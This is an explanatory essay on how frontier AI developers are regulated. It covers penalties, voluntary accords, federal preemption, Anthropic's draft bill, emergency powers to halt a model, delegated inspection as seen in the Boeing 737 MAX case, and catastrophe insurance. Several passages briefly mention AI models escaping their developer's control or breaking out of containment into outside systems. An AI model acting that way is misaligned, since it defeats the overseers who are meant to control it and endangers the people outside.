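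The European Union has the strongest powers in this table, but they are geographically limited. The Commission can take a model off the European market, yet a company in San Francisco could still use it to design its next one. The AI Act's code of practice also leaves much of the judgement to the developer, which writes its own safety framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable.

California's SB 53 leaves even more to developers, because it doesn't specify which tests they must run or how safe a model must be. A company that promises 60 tests and runs 45 may have broken the law, while one that promises 10 and runs all 10 has complied. The law is better at preventing broken promises than weak ones, and it gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise less. But it also makes developers' promises easier to compare, which may embarrass those that promise very little.

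Illinois requires safety audits, so the state does not have to rely entirely on the developer's account. The quality of the auditors therefore matters. California's SB 813 tried to address auditor quality by having the state approve private bodies that would certify developers. According to Crowell & Moring, California laws signed in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

### Eight minutes of revenue

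Most of these penalties are tiny for the largest developers. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, the company would earn enough to pay the largest fines in the following times. (The table includes a House draft from June 2026, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), which proposed daily fines.)

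| Penalty | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| A repeat violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| One violation of the June House draft, continuing for a year | $365 million | 2 days |
| The European maximum | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

The European figure is somewhat too high for a company growing this fast, because the Commission bases the fine on the previous year's turnover. It is still the only existing penalty here that could plausibly outweigh the profit from an early launch. In the two-company example, a $1.95 billion fine would make both companies careful if the chance of paying it were above 77%, an unusually high rate of enforcement.

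A law with small fines can still influence a company's decisions. Journalists may report a violation, a plaintiff might use it to help show that the company was negligent, and few executives want to explain to investors why an attorney general is suing the company. But these consequences depend on somebody discovering the violation, and SB 53 does not require outside audits.

### When companies keep their promises

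The White House accord has no penalties. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Under the one-page accord, companies should monitor their models during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team must check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them independently, and an independent board committee must receive reports from both.

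On paper this resembles the three lines of defence that banks use. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can choose a friendly auditor and give it a narrow question to answer. The signatories accept only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

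Evidence from American factories suggests when such promises are likely to work. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves by looking for, disclosing and correcting their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which plants then complied better with the law.

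Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because managers who volunteer tend to believe in what they are doing. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can be useful alongside ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

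The accord comes closer to meeting one of these conditions than the other because the companies volunteered, although they may have felt threatened during an autumn of incidents and investigations. But no federal regulator regularly inspects AI developers as environmental inspectors visit factories, so the companies that most need the accord are probably the least likely to follow it. The comparison is limited because a plant's emissions are much easier to measure than a model's intentions. Regulators also chose which plants to watch, so some of the difference could reflect the kind of plant they chose.

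### Whether states can still make rules

A federal law could preempt, or override, the state laws in the table, but no such law existed as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes a March 2026 legislative blueprint that asked Congress to override state laws the White House considered too burdensome. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that existing federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures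 is a statute.

The White House has sometimes succeeded in opposing state AI bills. In February, it told the leader of Utah's state senate that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

Technology companies argue that they need one set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on its assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues more persuasively in Keith (2026), *Panelists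 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that some state laws conflict, for example by requiring companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data needed to do so. This objection is weaker against frontier safety laws, which cover a few very rich companies and mostly require similar documents.

The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed a federal "floor" that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build better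 AI with little human involvement. A threshold based on public release would not cover such use.

Somebody would still have to decide which laws are stricter. A 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law with frequent audits and small fines might be stricter or weaker than a federal law with rare audits and large fines.

### Anthropic's draft bill

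In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill among a few congressional offices. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on what they found.

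Under a bill Anthropic has pitched to US lawmakers, the government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model itself.

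Wiblin lists several further obstacles. The commerce secretary would have to approve the case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the department's view. Any order would expire after 45 days, so the department would have to win nine times to keep a model shut down for a year. Wiblin also doubts whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as "present or impending", the draft's wording.

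Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It also contains a clause about states' power to halt models, including through their courts, though a drafting error left the clause disconnected from the rest of the bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) therefore argues that the bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz) reports that eight states suing OpenAI have already asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

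Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He said the draft translated proposals Anthropic had published in June, took its thresholds from California law, and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but accepted that courts shouldn't demand so much proof that officials could never use the power in an emergency. He also pointed to provisions Anthropic had added after the summer's incidents, which would let a court halt a model that a company used only internally and require developers to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems.

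Some critics accepted part of this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and thought its rules on evaluators' access to information were better than the FRONTIER Act's. But he considered the bill weaker overall, since its emergency power was weaker and it gave officials almost no authority to write new rules. Mowshowitz agreed that covering internal use was a big improvement, but objected that the break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen below the bill's thresholds for harm. He also argued that, for a frontier model, the halt should come immediately and the legal challenge afterward.

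Anthropic's own earlier position is the strongest evidence against the draft. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in June the company asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law. By October it was offering to override them in exchange for a bill that looked weaker than its June proposals. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes, which Cimino said would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. Wiblin pointed out that this still wouldn't let states order a shutdown.

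The theory of delegation would predict Anthropic's behaviour. A company that writes the terms of its own supervision has a reason to accept duties it already meets, such as publishing reports, and to resist a power that others could use to stop it. Its fear of the government may still be reasonable.

### When the government can stop a model

Without any dedicated law, the US government has already used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models. Anthropic cut off access on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Four months earlier, the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon.

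An official who dislikes a company could use a safety power to punish it. She might never have to issue an order, since a private threat could win political favours and would leave no record for a court to review. Wiblin thinks some people in the administration would use their discretion this way while ignoring dangerous research. Bullock also saw distrust of the executive branch as a respectable reason to limit its emergency powers.

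Requiring near-certainty before a halt would block some halts that are worth making, though. Suppose that wrongly halting a model for two weeks costs $1 billion, and that failing to halt a dangerous one costs $100 billion. A halt is then justified whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%, but a judge who demands proof of an imminent catastrophe will wait for far stronger evidence. A better way to limit abuse might be to allow a short halt on weaker evidence, publish the reasons and let the company challenge them within days. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the court as well, so that an unwilling commerce secretary couldn't block every case. This would also give more politicians a chance to harass a company.

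### Inspectors who know where to look

Even an honest regulator usually knows less than the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important duties in a proposed federal framework, including audits and tests for severe risks, depend on "unstated prerequisites". Requiring an audit by law is much easier than working out what a competent auditor should do.

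*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) shows how valuable a regulator's own judgement can be. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the same Gujarat pollution regulator as in the study of private auditors described earlier, and doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, and they improved compliance only slightly.

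The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. Duflo and her co-authors then used the results to model how the regulator chose which factories to inspect. The regulator concentrated on factories it suspected. Half of the factories received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. They estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

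This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which random assignment made auditors more honest. Random assignment prevented factories from choosing their auditors in that experiment, whereas here it prevented inspectors from using what they knew about the factories. A law on AI could apply both lessons by assigning outside evaluators independently while letting the regulator decide which models and claims they examine.

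AI regulators, however, would have less information than Gujarat's inspectors, who had visited factories for years and could see and smell some of the pollution. A new AI office would depend on incident reports, complaints from staff and whatever evaluators told it. Mowshowitz warns that under Anthropic's draft, the government's only source inside a company might be an evaluator that the company chose.

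### Boeing's employees as the regulator's agents

A government can try to make up for its lack of expertise by giving legal authority to people inside the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. These employees know the aircraft better than most officials could, but the manufacturer pays them, so they serve two principals.

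Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, new software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false data from a sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and, in its final report in September 2020, found among other problems that the FAA had created conflicts of interest by delegating work to Boeing.

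In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to present it to outsiders as an extension of an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed with this approach, and the committee found no evidence that he told the FAA about it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training for the MAX.

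The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this work for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, and the people who replied may have been unusually unhappy. But comparable figures are hard to find for AI companies, whose evaluators, unlike Boeing's, have no formal duty to the government.

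Congress tightened the rules in 2020. Four years later, an expert panel reviewing Boeing for the FAA found that the company had reorganised this work and reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate, particularly when setting salaries and choosing whom to furlough.

The FAA has delegated work for decades while flying has become much safer, so Boeing's case doesn't show that delegation always fails. But it does show that an argument executives can't waive is of limited use to an employee if the same executives control her pay. A law that made an AI company's head of safety personally responsible for certifying models would also need to say who could dismiss her, or it might mostly give the company somebody to blame.

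### Paperwork and outdated tests

Regulators and outside auditors, like internal auditors, may end up checking the paperwork instead of the tests. A developer can spend heavily on a thousand-page report without changing a dangerous model. Competition between auditors makes this worse. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock's warning that auditors without government licences would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft required auditors only to register, although Cimino said the company was considering ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

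The June House draft had stronger protections. Licensed auditors would have had full access to the largest developers' records, staff and systems, and would have checked every six months whether each developer was following its own safety plan. But they would have had little basis for objecting to a bad plan if the developer followed it fully.

More precise rules can fail because they preserve poor tests. If Congress had copied Anthropic's 2023 testing rules into law, developers might still have to measure a sixfold safety margin that Anthropic found impractical within a year. A test that was informative when a law passed might be trivial for the next model, and a company could then cite a perfect score as proof of safety.

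Lawmakers can reduce this problem by putting the general duty in the statute and letting a regulator update the tests. The FRONTIER Act gives officials strong powers to write such rules. This makes political misuse easier, because an official can write a test that only a disfavoured company will fail. An expiry date is a cruder solution. The audit duties and the freeze on state laws in the June draft would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

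The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress shouldn't pass it without narrowing its restrictions on states and strengthening federal powers. State laws would then remain useful partly as experiments. For example, if Illinois' audits find problems that California's reports miss, Congress could require audits too.

### Liability and insurance

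A government can make companies pay for the harm they cause instead of deciding in advance which tests to require. In principle, a developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would choose the right amount of care using everything it knew, including facts that no regulator had thought to ask about. But limited liability weakens this incentive when a company is "judgment-proof", meaning that a catastrophe would cost more than the company owns.

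Insurance can reduce harm, even though it usually creates moral hazard of its own. A fully insured company has less reason to be careful. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers still reduce harm when something was already preventing companies from taking enough care, and the insurer corrects that problem by more than its cover weakens their caution.

Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion has a 1% annual chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance, saving society an expected $1 billion a year (0.5% × $200 billion). The company can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected saving is just $250 million a year, and it doesn't buy the safeguard.

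Now suppose the law requires the company to insure against the whole $200 billion, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss:

| | Annual saving to the company from the safeguard | Does the company buy it for $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $250 million | No |
| Insurer can check the safeguard and lowers the premium | $1 billion | Yes |
| Insurer can't check, so the premium stays the same | Nothing | No |

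In the last case, the company has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. It would now refuse a $100 million safeguard that it would previously have bought.

Insurers can avoid that outcome by leaving the company to pay part of each loss, inspecting its work, making cover depend on particular safeguards, or refusing a claim if the company broke the terms. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But some insurers charge too little to win customers. Others encourage policyholders to complete checklists or hide information that might help someone sue them, so insurance can produce the same paperwork as a weak audit.

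Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers punish a company for an unreliable product even if no court does, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company. He also thinks AI companies are prone to the relevant mistakes because they are racing for market share and many have optimistic founders.

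He doesn't expect the ordinary insurance market to solve the problem, because insurers typically exclude such catastrophes. A broad requirement to buy a little insurance could make matters worse by adding moral hazard without much inspection. He would rather require only a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then lose money when another was careless, and the insurer could inspect them all without losing them to a more lenient competitor. He would forbid developers to rely on a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because it would have little independence. He also favours rules that make clear in advance who must pay, without requiring victims to prove fault.

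Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more insurance, although he says that it didn't fund his research. His proposal also depends on the insurer being able to estimate the risk. If it can't tell a 1% chance of disaster from a 0.5% chance, it can't reward the developer for halving the risk, and the numbers it would need come from the same evaluators whose incentives caused the problem. An insurer has more reason than a committee to check the evaluators' reports, because it loses its own money if it believes a false one. But it can't lose more than it can pay, so this incentive offers little protection against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer too.
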